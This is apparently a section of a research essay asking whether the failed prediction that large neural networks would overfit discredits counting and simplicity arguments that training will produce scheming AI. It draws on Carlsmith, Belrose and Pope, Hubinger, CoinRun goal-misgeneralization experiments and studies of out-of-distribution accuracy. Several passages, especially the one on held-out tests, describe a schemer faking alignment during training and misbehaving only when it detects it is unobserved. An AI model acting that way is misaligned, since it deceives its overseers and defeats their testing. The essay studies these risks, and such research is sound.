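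Zhang and colleagues concluded that understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization. The LessWrong retrospective *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, from April 2026, goes further and treats their experiments as the end of attempts to explain the results by showing that networks are secretly simple. If this is right, the basic method of the a priori reasoning was wrong, because theorists tried to learn about the one function that training returns by proving things about all the functions it might have returned. Their theorems were correct, but it took experiments to show that the method left out what mattered. The best support for this view is Nagarajan and Kolter's construction, in which two-sided uniform bounds fail even when the class contains only functions that training returns. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* counts somewhat against it, because its guarantees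 for linear regression still rest on a form of uniform convergence.

Wilson writes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." He argues that older tools, especially PAC-Bayes and the bound for countable classes, describe the results well. Large networks have what he calls a soft inductive bias, which means they can represent almost anything but are more likely to learn some solutions than others.

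Wilson reproduces the supposedly strange behaviour in much simpler models. For example, he uses a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, such as $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$ with $\gamma > 1$. It follows simple patterns sensibly and can also fit pure noise exactly. He also compared polynomials on three problems with training sets of various sizes. A 15th-order polynomial with this kind of penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-order polynomial every time. As with Bishop's ninth-order polynomial, a suitable penalty prevents the wild swings without removing any coefficients.

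Curth and colleagues support a narrower version of this verdict. They replace the raw number of parameters with an effective number, based on how a model combines the training labels to make its predictions. With this measure, double descent becomes the classical U-shaped curve for the simpler methods they studied, but this does not explain deep networks.

Wilson argues that a priori reasoning about training was always possible, but people used the wrong measure. They treated all the functions that fit the data as equally likely instead of weighting them by the learner's preferences. If he is right, the failed overfitting forecast is a warning about arguments that make this mistake, and has little bearing on arguments that try to weight the functions correctly. But his case is stronger as an explanation than as a prediction. The mathematics of PAC-Bayes was available by 1999, but Dziugaite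 and Roy didn't get a useful value from it for an overparameterized network until 2017, after the random-label experiments.

In August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues identified a gap in explanations like Wilson's. Classical theorems connect generalization to the simplicity of a whole class of functions, and hold for any data source. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the single function that training returns, measured by its norm, smoothness or description length. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to good predictions. Such simplicity also depends on a choice of language or units, as the regression example with rescaled inputs shows.

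They consider and reject compression bounds as a possible counterexample. Such a bound is tight only when functions that are simple under the chosen weights fit the data, which depends on the data. A preference for simple functions works if the world, or the way people collect and organize data, produces patterns that are simple in the same sense. Some researchers look for such matches in individual fields. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that natural images have statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to find. Damien Teney and colleagues report that the usual simplicity bias is close to ideal for image classification but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

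If Sterkenburg and colleagues are right, premise 3 covers only part of what was missing from the forecast. A theorist who knew exactly which functions training is biased toward would still have needed to know whether those functions suit photographs, which mathematics alone could not establish. The network trained on random labels had the same bias as the successful one, but its labels contained no pattern for that bias to match.

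## Counting arguments about overfitting and about goals

Premise 4 of the argument from precedent is that a priori claims about learned goals rest on the same kind of reasoning as the failed forecast about overfitting. Belrose and Pope make the most direct case for this premise in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They replace schemers with overfitting networks in the counting argument for scheming and reach a conclusion now known to be false.

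The original counting argument about goals comes from Carlsmith's 2023 report. In his gold-coin example, a system that isn't scheming has to want the coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself, while a schemer could want almost anything beyond the episode, the period over which developers score its behaviour.

| Step | About scheming | About overfitting |
|---|---|---|
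| 1 | Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high reward. | Networks need to compute fairly specific functions to do well on new data. |
| 2 | Schemers can earn high reward with a very wide range of goals. | Networks that overfit can do almost anything on new data. |
| 3 | So there are "more" schemers that earn high reward than non-schemers that do. | So there are "more" networks that overfit than networks that generalize. |
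| 4 | So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer. | So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a network that overfits. |

Belrose and Pope say that the premises about overfitting are stronger than the premises about goals. The overfitting premises are certainly more precise, because one can count the functions on a finite set of inputs. Carlsmith admits that the space of possible goals isn't well defined and seems to be infinite, and that "more" must therefore refer to a measure, a rule for how large each part of the space is. He uses "count" loosely to mean such a measure.

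### Four-digit addition

Belrose and Pope illustrate the overfitting argument with a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are $10{,}000 \times 10{,}000$ possible problems, or 100 million, and the correct sums run from 0 to 19,998, which makes 19,999 possible answers. A function gives one of these answers to each problem, whether or not it is the right one. The number of functions is

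$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.10\times10^{430{,}100{,}828}.$$

The training set contained 992 problems. If the answers to those are fixed at their correct values, there remain

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000-992} \approx 2.75\times10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

functions with a perfect training score. Belrose and Pope tried to compute the share of these that also get more than half of the other problems right, but the result was too small for their software. A rough estimate by hand is one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$. If training picked among these functions at random, nobody would ever see a network learn to add. Yet in the 2022 experiments that they cite, by Caballero and colleagues, networks did generalize to new problems.

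The count includes many functions that a given network can't represent. Specifying an arbitrary function from the count takes about 179 megabytes, so a network with fewer than about 45 million 32-bit parameters can't represent even half of them. Excluding the functions a network can't represent doesn't correct the forecast, because the poisoned networks of Huang and colleagues show that real networks can represent bad functions and that a search can find them.

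The same counting argument predicts that larger networks will generalize worse, since they can represent more functions and most functions generalize badly. Belrose and Pope reply that wider networks usually generalize better and never worse, at least when engineers adjust the starting parameters and step sizes to suit the width. The double-descent experiments cast some doubt on "never", because some networks in them did worse than narrower ones, but those experiments did not use this adjustment. The overall trend is still the opposite of the prediction.

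The addition example shows that "most functions that fit the training data have property X" does not imply "training will probably return a function with property X". It is still unclear who makes that inference about goals.

### The strict version and the hazy one

Carlsmith does not endorse the argument in the table, which he calls the strict counting argument. He says he can't yet make sense of its last step. The step would be valid if every system in the count earned the same reward and suited SGD's inductive biases equally well, so that SGD was equally likely to produce any of them. But schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might affect which one SGD produces. He compares the mistake to arguing that nobody will ever build a working car because almost no arrangement of car parts works.

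Carlsmith also gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If SGD picked at random, the odds against a non-schemer would be about $10^{30}$ to 1. But if a step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps would overcome those odds, and training a very large network may take more than a million steps. The extra steps help only if non-schemers have some advantage that training can favor, such as needing less computation. He thinks it plausible that they do, and calls this a key source of hope.

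Carlsmith is moved instead by what he calls the hazy counting argument, which has a weaker conclusion. The argument is that there seem to be many ways for a system to end up as a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a strong account of why training won't select a schemer. The number of goals still matters here. A system could in principle seek reward because it wants the staff who built it to get raises, but Carlsmith wouldn't give that story significant weight by default. He finds scheming more plausible partly because so many different goals lead to it.

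In *Summing up Scheming AIs (Section 5)*, Carlsmith adds that the hazy version doesn't divide confidence among systems in proportion to their number. In this version, he asks why anyone would assume that training has produced something other than a schemer if advanced systems pursue goals and understand their situation, many goals would lead them to scheme, and schemers would do almost perfectly in training. He calls the argument unprincipled and informal, and worries that it feels convincing to him mainly because the people around him take scheming seriously.

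Belrose and Pope answer that the hazy version rests on the same assumption as the strict one, but states it more vaguely. A parallel argument about overfitting is that, because there seem to be lots of ways for a network to overfit massively and still do well in training, we should give substantial weight to the possibility that it will overfit. Many researchers once found that argument appealing, but the evidence went against it.

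The evidence counts more against the strict version of the argument than against the weaker one. The strict version makes overfitting practically certain, so a single network that learns to add is enough to refute it. The weaker version only gives a possibility substantial weight, which can be reasonable even if the possibility doesn't come about. But the overfitting record also weakens the inference from "nobody can explain why training would avoid this" to "training may well not avoid it". Training strongly favored functions that generalize long before anyone could explain why, and theorists still disagreed about the explanation in 2026.

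### Three answers about a random chord

Belrose and Pope trace the fault in both arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing favours one over another. Coins and dice seem to support the rule because people make them to behave that way. Even with dice, the result depends on how the possibilities are defined. A die can take many orientations in the air, and if each were equally likely when it came to rest, it would nearly always balance on an edge or a corner. Dividing the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give any event a 50% chance.

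*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, the LessWrong post from May 2026, makes the point with a puzzle by the nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the same circle.

- Pick two random points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The chord is longer than a side if the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
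- Pick a random radius and a random point along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the half of the radius nearer the centre, so the probability is 1/2.
- Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its middle. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies inside a circle half as wide, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

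All three methods spread probability evenly over something and are reasonable readings of "at random". Specifying how the chord will be drawn resolves the disagreement. Two spins of a pointer give 1/3, and a dart equally likely to land anywhere in the circle gives 1/4.

The probability of scheming also depends on how the possibilities are divided. An even split between "schemer" and "not a schemer" gives 50%. Carlsmith sorts the systems that would earn high reward into four kinds, including schemers, and an even split among those gives 25%. An even split among individual goals gives nearly 100%. The post compares the choice to a map projection. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and the share of goals that look dangerous likewise depends on how one lays them out. Training plays the part of the pointer or the dart, so the way to choose among these numbers is to find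 out more about training.

One reader replied that the choice hardly matters, because goals compatible with human survival will occupy a tiny share of almost any space unless someone deliberately builds very specific information into it. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and compared it to an example from biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs, yet a selection process managed to produce legs reliably without much difficulty. The author thinks nobody really knows whether it is hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces harmless goals.

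Rejecting the principle of indifference altogether also has a drawback. Suppose that one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and there are no clues. A probability near one in a thousand for any particular resident seems about right, even though nobody chose the murderer by a fair lottery. Carlsmith raised cases like this in a reply to Belrose and Pope. He asked why it is sensible to spread one's confidence evenly in these cases but not in the case of scheming, where one knows very little about SGD's biases.

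#### Could indifference apply to goals but not to functions?

The philosopher Michael Huemer defends a restricted form of the principle. Where one quantity explains another, he allows indifference about the first but not about the second. This restriction might distinguish the two columns of the table. If a network had a "goal slot" and a separate, general planning engine that worked toward whatever goal the slot contained, the goal would explain the network's behaviour. One could then be indifferent among goals without being indifferent among the functions that networks compute.

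Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's view, and they argue that the counting argument would fail even if it were true, because training is unlikely to produce such a slot. An engine that can serve any goal has to store a lot of information that is useless for its current goal. Networks trained end to end on one task usually outperform assemblies of separately trained, reusable parts.

They add an example to show that even an explicit goal inside a system may be a poor guide to what the system does. A hospital's planning program gets many operation plans from a language model, scores each one for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. They expect that, given enough plans, the program will pick ones that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital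 into cancelling surgery, though that would also avoid lawsuits. The system in this thought experiment is rather passive, since it only chooses among plans from another source. The example is less persuasive about a system that works out its own plans and checks them against a detailed model of the world, which is the kind Carlsmith has in mind.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger, whose 2022 talk is one source of the counting argument, raised a different objection in the discussion that followed the essay. He agreed that counting functions predicts overfitting, but took this to show that functions are the wrong things to count. He thought one should instead count programs, or settings of a network's parameters, including every way of producing the same function.

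For example, suppose a program is a string of 20 bits, and the machine that runs it ignores any bits it doesn't need. A simple rule that answers every question correctly takes 5 bits. The other 15 can be anything, so $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ programs carry out the rule. A lookup table that stores the training answers takes 12 bits, and the other 8 determine what it outputs on new questions. So $2^8 = 256$ programs use the lookup table, and each computes a different function.

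| | Functions | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 1 | 32,768 |
| Lookup table | 256 | 256 |

Choosing uniformly at random among the functions gives a lookup table with 99.6% probability, but choosing uniformly at random among the programs gives the rule with 99.2% probability. These opposite predictions differ more than the answers in Bertrand's puzzle, which ranged only from a quarter to a half depending on the method.

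In general, a function whose shortest program takes $k$ bits gets about $2^{-k}$ of the total. Belrose objected that this isn't indifference, since it gives short programs an exponential advantage. Hubinger replied that the advantage follows from letting each bit be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and isn't itself an assumption. Hubinger is right about the arithmetic, but the result also depends on the machine that runs the programs. On a machine that needed 18 bits for the rule, only four programs would carry it out, and programs that use lookup tables would outnumber them.

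#### Did anyone mean to count functions?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Hubinger about what the earlier arguments had meant. He pointed out that people who make counting arguments usually talk about "bits" and "complexity", terms that fit counting programs or parameter settings rather than functions. He therefore considered the comparison with overfitting a straw man.

Hubinger's talk gives some support to both readings. He uses an analogy from Christianity to describe three kinds of well-behaved system. One kind, like Jesus Christ, has God's values. Another, like Martin Luther, consults the Bible to learn what God wants. The third, like Blaise Pascal, behaves well because it expects punishment otherwise. Hubinger said that there is essentially only one Christ, that there are more Luthers, and that there is a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about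 anything. This sounds like a count of goals, but he presented it as a rough way to find out how many bits it takes to specify each kind. When an audience member asked which space he was counting in, he said he usually meant either parameter space or function space.

Greenblatt didn't defend the talk's details. He said the claim that there is only one Christ is wrong for a real network, because many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. He called the talk sloppy but thought someone could recover a reasonable argument from it.

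#### Does the measure fit neural networks?

Counting programs predicts generalization, which is a point in its favour but doesn't establish that the count describes neural networks. Belrose argued that it doesn't, because gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a structure with a fixed size and running time rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger answered that one can restrict the count to programs of a fixed size, and that he uses program length only because it is easy to reason about. He agreed that using program length gets some things about neural networks badly wrong.

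Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, agreed that counting parameter settings makes more sense than counting functions. He cited evidence that the volume of parameter space a function occupies roughly predicts how often SGD finds it. But an argument for scheming then has to show that schemers occupy more of that space than non-schemers do. Turner knew of no one who had shown this, and Hubinger had said that researchers don't understand parameter space well enough to do the count effectively. Turner considered programs on an idealized machine even less relevant than functions, because nothing connected them to how networks learn.

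Belrose suggested using the mathematics of very wide networks, which describes how probability is distributed over the functions a random network might compute. Hubinger said this was exactly the sort of count he liked, but added that it is very hard to get from such low-level properties of a network to a high-level one like deception.

### What the corrected count says about goals

The 20-bit machine can give an idea of what such a count would involve. Suppose that every capable system uses 8 bits for its general skills. An honest system needs another $g$ bits to specify the goal that its trainers intended. A schemer doesn't need that particular goal, but it needs $s$ bits for the extra reasoning that leads from a long-term goal to good behaviour in training. Its remaining bits can spell out any goal at all. The ratio is then

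$$\frac{\text{programs that scheme}}{\text{programs that are honest}} = \frac{2^{12-s}}{2^{12-g}} = 2^{\,g-s}.$$

If the intended goal takes 6 bits to specify, there are 64 honest programs. There are 512 schemers if the extra reasoning for scheming takes 3 bits, and 16 if it takes 8. Schemers therefore outnumber honest programs when the goal takes more bits than the extra reasoning, and are outnumbered when it takes fewer. Nobody has measured either number of bits in a neural network.

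The success of large networks on new data is little evidence about whether they will scheme. A lookup table for addition needs about 14.3 bits per answer, or about 14,200 bits for 992 problems, so doubling the training data doubles the table. A short program can add numbers of any length, so it stays the same size. A schemer doesn't need a table either, because it gets the training problems right by working out what its trainers want, and that reasoning needn't get longer as the training data grow. The counting argument therefore strongly supports the prediction that networks will learn to add, but it doesn't settle whether they will scheme.

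Greenblatt's own version of the argument tries to supply the counts. He suggests that to do well in training, a capable network has to predict many long-run outcomes but needs to compute something that matches the reward almost exactly only once. If a goal forms around one of the quantities the network already computes, far more of the candidates will be long-run outcomes than close matches for reward. This argument at least starts from what a network would have to compute, but it also assumes that the network has something like a goal slot, which Belrose and Pope deny.

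#### Does counting still do any work?

Zack Davis, a LessWrong writer, reasonably asked in a later review of the essay what counting contributes to the argument if simplicity determines the candidates' weights. A lottery ticket will almost certainly lose because most tickets lose and every ticket has the same chance. But if a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, one can be confident that its bias is close to 60%, even though nearly all possible guesses about the bias are wrong.

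Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. In terms of counting, "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on far outnumber "the goal is helpfulness". In terms of simplicity, "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever random bits come next in memory will serve as the goal. Both descriptions give the same factor of $2^g$ in the formula above. Neither predicts overfitting, so Byrnes concluded that the essay's comparison was mistaken. Davis, who had rated the essay highly for its central point, cut his rating sharply in response.

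Byrnes also discusses the other term, $s$. He grants that a count gives evidence against a network's being able to plan far ahead and deceive people effectively, since most networks can't. However, people who argue about the goals of very powerful AI already assume that training has produced those abilities. On this view, that assumption already accounts for most of $s$, and any goal that takes many bits to specify will lose out to a random one. Scheming may still have a disadvantage, because a system that deceives people has to keep track of both the truth and its story, which takes extra computation. Byrnes accepts that this is evidence against scheming, but thinks it might be very weak evidence. He also accepts that counting arguments provide negligible evidence about systems for which scheming isn't a realistic option.

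The equivalence answers Davis's question but weakens the counting argument. If counting and simplicity always agree, the number of possible goals is not separate evidence. The argument then depends entirely on $g$ and $s$, and on whether networks weigh programs this way at all. Davis also kept a narrower objection to the common argument that a network won't learn what its trainers want because there are many ways to do well in training. Stated that generally, the argument would also rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis and assistants that follow instructions in languages their instruction training didn't cover.

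### The simplicity argument and its parody

Some writers skip the counting and argue directly that schemers are simpler. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways this could matter. A simple goal might take up fewer parameters and leave more free for earning reward. Or SGD might prefer simple networks even when they earn no more reward than others.

Belrose and Pope object that "simple" has no settled meaning here. If it means having a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely outcomes, then "schemers are simpler" only means "schemers are more likely", which is what the argument was supposed to prove. If it refers to the real inductive biases of neural networks, the claim has to be checked against evidence, which they think points away from scheming. One of their reasons is that deep networks act somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with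 the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need. That reason is weaker for systems that write out their reasoning before they answer, because the chain can run through the text instead of fitting into one pass through the layers.

They also parody the simplicity argument for scheming by arguing that SGD will prefer overfitting because it is simpler. Outside its training set, an overfitting network can do something extremely simple, such as giving the same answer every time, while a network that generalizes has to behave in complicated ways on new inputs. They find the parody about as plausible as the original, and since the parody's conclusion is false, they reject arguments of this form.

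Carlsmith replied that a function that fits the training data but behaves quite differently on all other inputs doesn't seem simple. The addition example supports him. Always outputting 0 outside the training data is simple, but the program must also contain a table of the 992 training answers, which makes it far longer than a program that adds. Carlsmith also found it odd to say that simplicity predicts overfitting, since a preference for simple functions is a leading explanation of why networks don't overfit. The parody fails because its premise is false, so it doesn't show that the form of the argument is flawed.

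However, his reply does suggest a check on the original argument. The parody is wrong because it accounts for the complexity of only the part of the network that handles new inputs. An argument that schemers are simple because their goals are simple has the same flaw, since it leaves out the reasoning that connects the goal to good behaviour. Carlsmith agrees, and considers the simplicity argument weak because the extra reasoning seems to him to matter more than any simplicity gained from the goal.

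Premise 4 is therefore true of the strict counting argument when it treats functions or individual goals as equally likely. The addition networks refute that way of predicting what training will select, whatever the subject. The premise is false of arguments that count programs or parameter settings, and of simplicity arguments that measure the whole system, because those predict that networks will generalize. The hazy argument is still a reason not to dismiss scheming, but a weaker one than before training was found to strongly favor some outcomes in ways nobody had foreseen. None of the remaining arguments yet justifies predicting that training will probably produce a schemer. Hubinger said during the 2024 exchange that he had no airtight argument for that prediction, and that he now expected more from experiments than from theory.

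## How predicting goals differs from predicting test error

The lesson of the failed overfitting prediction applies to learned goals only if the two subjects are alike, even where the arguments have the same form. Predicting goals differs from predicting test error in at least four ways. Rival goals lead to different behavior only when conditions change, several simple goals may fit the same training, a test may not reveal a bad goal, and a claim about goals is a forecast rather than a guarantee like a VC bound. Each difference weakens the comparison somewhat, but there is a good reply to each.

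### When the coin moves

Classical learning theory, including its prediction that large networks would overfit, concerns new examples from the same source as the training examples. If two goals earn equal reward on every example from that source, their rewards can differ only on examples from elsewhere. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a simple video game that generates a new layout for every level. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

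The researchers then moved the coin to random places the player could reach. The trained agent, the program that controls the player, still got past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to use them for something other than what its trainers rewarded.

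"Go right" and "go to the wall" both fit this behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the player could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The system also has a critic, which estimates future reward, and training uses those estimates to improve the agent. The estimates were highest when the player was just short of the wall, and whether the coin was present made no noticeable difference. The agent and the critic had trained on the same levels and rewards but learned different substitutes for the coin.

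Nothing in learning theory rules this out. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give the usual form of a guarantee for data from a new source $\mathcal{D}'$:

$$|\,\mathrm{acc}_{\mathcal{D}}(f)-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathcal{D}'}(f)\,|\;\le\; d(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}')$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}$ is the accuracy of a model $f$ on each source, and $d$ measures how different the sources are, for example by the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two sources. The coin is at the right-hand end in every training level. If it is there in only 5% of the new levels, the distance is at least 0.95, so the guarantee allows a success rate of 100% to fall to 5%.

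Small changes to training remedied the problem in this game. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, and more randomization helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in the level.

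*CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the original experiment, is evidence against crude counting arguments about goals. It used 100,000 training levels. An agent could have scored well by going right by default and memorizing the 2% of levels (2,000) that were exceptions, and astronomically many functions do that. Training found the general rule instead, as in the addition example.

But the remedy worked because someone knew which coincidence to remove from training. Another game, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, required more variety. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though it was no longer reliable.

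### Do good scores carry over to new conditions?

Belrose and Pope reply that good performance usually carries over, and they cite Miller and colleagues, who tested more than 3,000 models, each on held-out examples from its training source and on examples from a different source. When Miller's team plotted the two accuracies against each other, on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the models often fell close to a straight line. The table's last column gives the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

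| Training source | New source | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | similar photographs collected later | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | similar photographs collected later | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from automatic cameras | photographs from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |

The wildlife figure is for models pretrained on ImageNet; for models trained from scratch, it was only 0.536. On CIFAR-10, old methods such as nearest-neighbour classification fell on the same line as deep networks, and longer training moved a network along that line. The guarantee above would have allowed much more scatter. This is a second case in which networks behaved better than worst-case theory guaranteed, and it is the best reason to think that the precedent extends to new conditions.

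The line means only that models with higher accuracy on the old source tend to have higher accuracy on the new one, not that accuracy stays the same. That is little help in choosing between models with equal scores, which is the problem with rival goals. Miller and colleagues found an example in Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in tissue samples. The new samples came from a hospital absent from the training data, and hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

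Some later studies found the opposite relation. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, also used Camelyon17. (ID means "in-distribution", or from the old source, and OOD means "out-of-distribution", or from a new one.) They retrained the last layer of each of ten trained networks many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, more passes slightly raised accuracy on the old hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The pattern disappeared when they plotted only the ten-pass models from all ten networks together, which may be why earlier studies missed it. They also found inverse relations in four of five other datasets.

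In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to find signs of disease in chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Overall, the correlation between the models' accuracy on the original four collections and on the fifth was 0.86. But their program found 55,000 X-rays in the fifth collection, 77% of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60, so models that were more accurate on the original collections tended to be less accurate on these X-rays.

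Because the program was searching for such a subset, finding one is less striking. However, Salaudeen and colleagues checked the result on models that were not used in the search, and random subsets kept the positive correlation. The size of the problem also varied a lot. In a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a clear inverse relation held only 6% of the new images.

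*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the relation can also reverse for methods that memorize noisy data containing irrelevant features. The earlier regression example, in which the exact fit spread the noise across many weak directions and added error equal to about 1% of the noise variance, suggests how this could happen. If a new source had 100 times as much variance in those directions, the added error would be 100 times as high, or about equal to the noise variance. Harmless fitting of noise did much to discredit the classical forecast, but it can depend on the source staying the same.

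The collections that do show a straight line may not test whether a model relies on misleading features. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most of the leading ones don't change those features in a way that would expose such reliance. If grass in the background suggests "horse" in both sources, a model can rely on grass without losing accuracy. The results of Miller and colleagues are good evidence that networks cope with modest changes, but weak evidence about a goal that departs from the intended one only when a particular coincidence in the training data no longer holds.

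### Several simple candidates

A preference for simplicity works against functions that memorize, because they need a table of answers that grows with the data. The goal "go right" needs no such table, and it succeeds on every new level that has the coin in the usual place. It is also at least as simple as "get the coin", so a preference for simplicity doesn't rule it out.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, make a similar point using singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. They compare an intended solution with a simpler, unintended one after $n$ training examples. Leaving out smaller terms, their formulas give

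$$\ln\frac{P(\text{simpler})}{P(\text{intended})}\;\approx\; n\,(\ell_{\text{int}}-\ell_{\text{sim}})+(\lambda_{\text{int}}-\lambda_{\text{sim}})\ln n$$

where $\ell$ is a solution's average loss on the training data and $\lambda$ measures its complexity.

Suppose the two solutions have the same loss and their complexities differ by 50. The expression is then about 345 after 1,000 examples and 576 after 100,000, so more data of the same kind strengthens the preference for the simpler solution. But if the intended solution's loss is lower by just 0.01, the expression is about −424 after 100,000 examples, which overwhelmingly favours the intended solution. Moving the coin in a few levels creates a small difference in loss like this.

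The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the solutions such a learner would prefer. Under the formula, extra data can also favour the intended goal from the start, if that goal is the simpler one. The mathematics doesn't determine which goal is simpler for a given network, and the corrected counting argument had the same problem.

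People's guesses about simplicity may not help much in predicting goals. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Both "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" fitted the training perfectly, and it's hard to see how anyone could have worked out beforehand that the agent would follow colour rather than shape.

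Measurements can give better predictions. In the forum post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, researchers trained a language model to sort Spanish computer code from English prose. The model could have used either the language or the type of text to do this. When the researchers tested it on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language. They repeated the experiment with 663 pairs of features, drawn from a list of 37, and gave each feature a strength, much like a chess rating. They could then use the difference between two strengths to predict which feature the model would follow. For pairs that weren't used to calculate the strengths, this prediction was correct 92.4% of the time.

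Some of the weakest features matter for safety, including whether a text contains lies and whether a reply flatters the user's mistaken beliefs. If training data accidentally links one of these to a more conspicuous feature, such as writing style, the model will probably learn the style instead. The strengths also depended on the training method. Strengths under this kind of training were only weakly related to strengths for a simple classifier that read the network's internal activity. The main experiments used a small model, and the post's writer thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, though probably not the overall story.

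Belrose and Pope's side can reply that ordinary image classification also has several simple candidate solutions. A network could recognize airplanes by the blue sky behind them, and networks often do use such shortcuts, but image classifiers are still useful. Developers can also influence which solution a network learns. In the forum post's experiments, describing the weaker feature in the prompt during training usually moved the model toward it. So we shouldn't expect the worst goal just because several simple ones are possible. But the success of large networks mainly shows that training avoids memorization, and that doesn't settle which simple goal a system will have.

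### What a held-out test can expose

Overfitting is easy to detect. If a researcher sets aside 10,000 photographs and tests a finished classifier on them once, the measured error will be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error with 95% confidence, no matter how many parameters the classifier has. People who trained networks in the 1990s used such tests to discover that the forecast of overfitting was wrong, even though they had no better theory.

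The 1.4-point figure depends on the test photographs being a fair sample of what the classifier will be given later. No test is a fair sample for a system that behaves well because it recognizes the test. A system that misbehaves only when it finds signs that nobody is checking its work will pass any number of tests that lack those signs. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue more broadly that two networks with the same scores can compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently in new conditions. They conclude that standard tests are not enough to establish that a widely used, generally capable system is safe.

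But many bad goals would show up in ordinary testing. The CoinRun agent failed as soon as the coin was moved, because it went right whether or not it was being tested. To avoid detection, a system would have to recognize tests reliably, including those that closely imitate normal use, or it would sometimes misbehave where researchers could see it. Researchers can also read a system's written reasoning or study its internal activity, though nobody knows how well these methods would work against a very capable schemer.

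The ease of testing also matters for the objection that engineers had already solved overfitting by trial and error. On this view, the first people to train large networks often did see overfitting, and they adjusted their methods until it went away. Later successes would then show that the problem was solvable, but not that people had been wrong to expect it. Developers have not yet gone through this process with scheming, and if the first serious failure were bad enough, they might not get to try again.

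Zhang and colleagues' experiments answer part of this objection, since their convolutional networks did well on new CIFAR-10 photographs even without the usual remedies for overfitting. But researchers had improved the convolutional design over decades, largely by comparing test scores, and plainer networks of about the same size did much worse. So trial and error did contribute to the good results, but more by improving the design of networks than by producing remedies for overfitting.

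That process worked because every trial gave a quick and reliable result. If developers chose among AI designs by their scores on a test that schemers pass, the same process would do nothing to remove scheming. This is the most important of the four differences for scheming, but it matters much less for goals like "go right".

### A guarantee and a forecast

A network that generalizes well cannot contradict Vapnik's bound. The claim "Training will probably produce a schemer" predicts what will happen, so it is much easier to refute. If someone claimed that 90% of training runs of a certain kind produce schemers, five independent runs known to have produced none would almost refute the claim, because the chance of that result would be one in 100,000. The same result would not refute a claimed rate of 25%, because its probability would then be about 24%.

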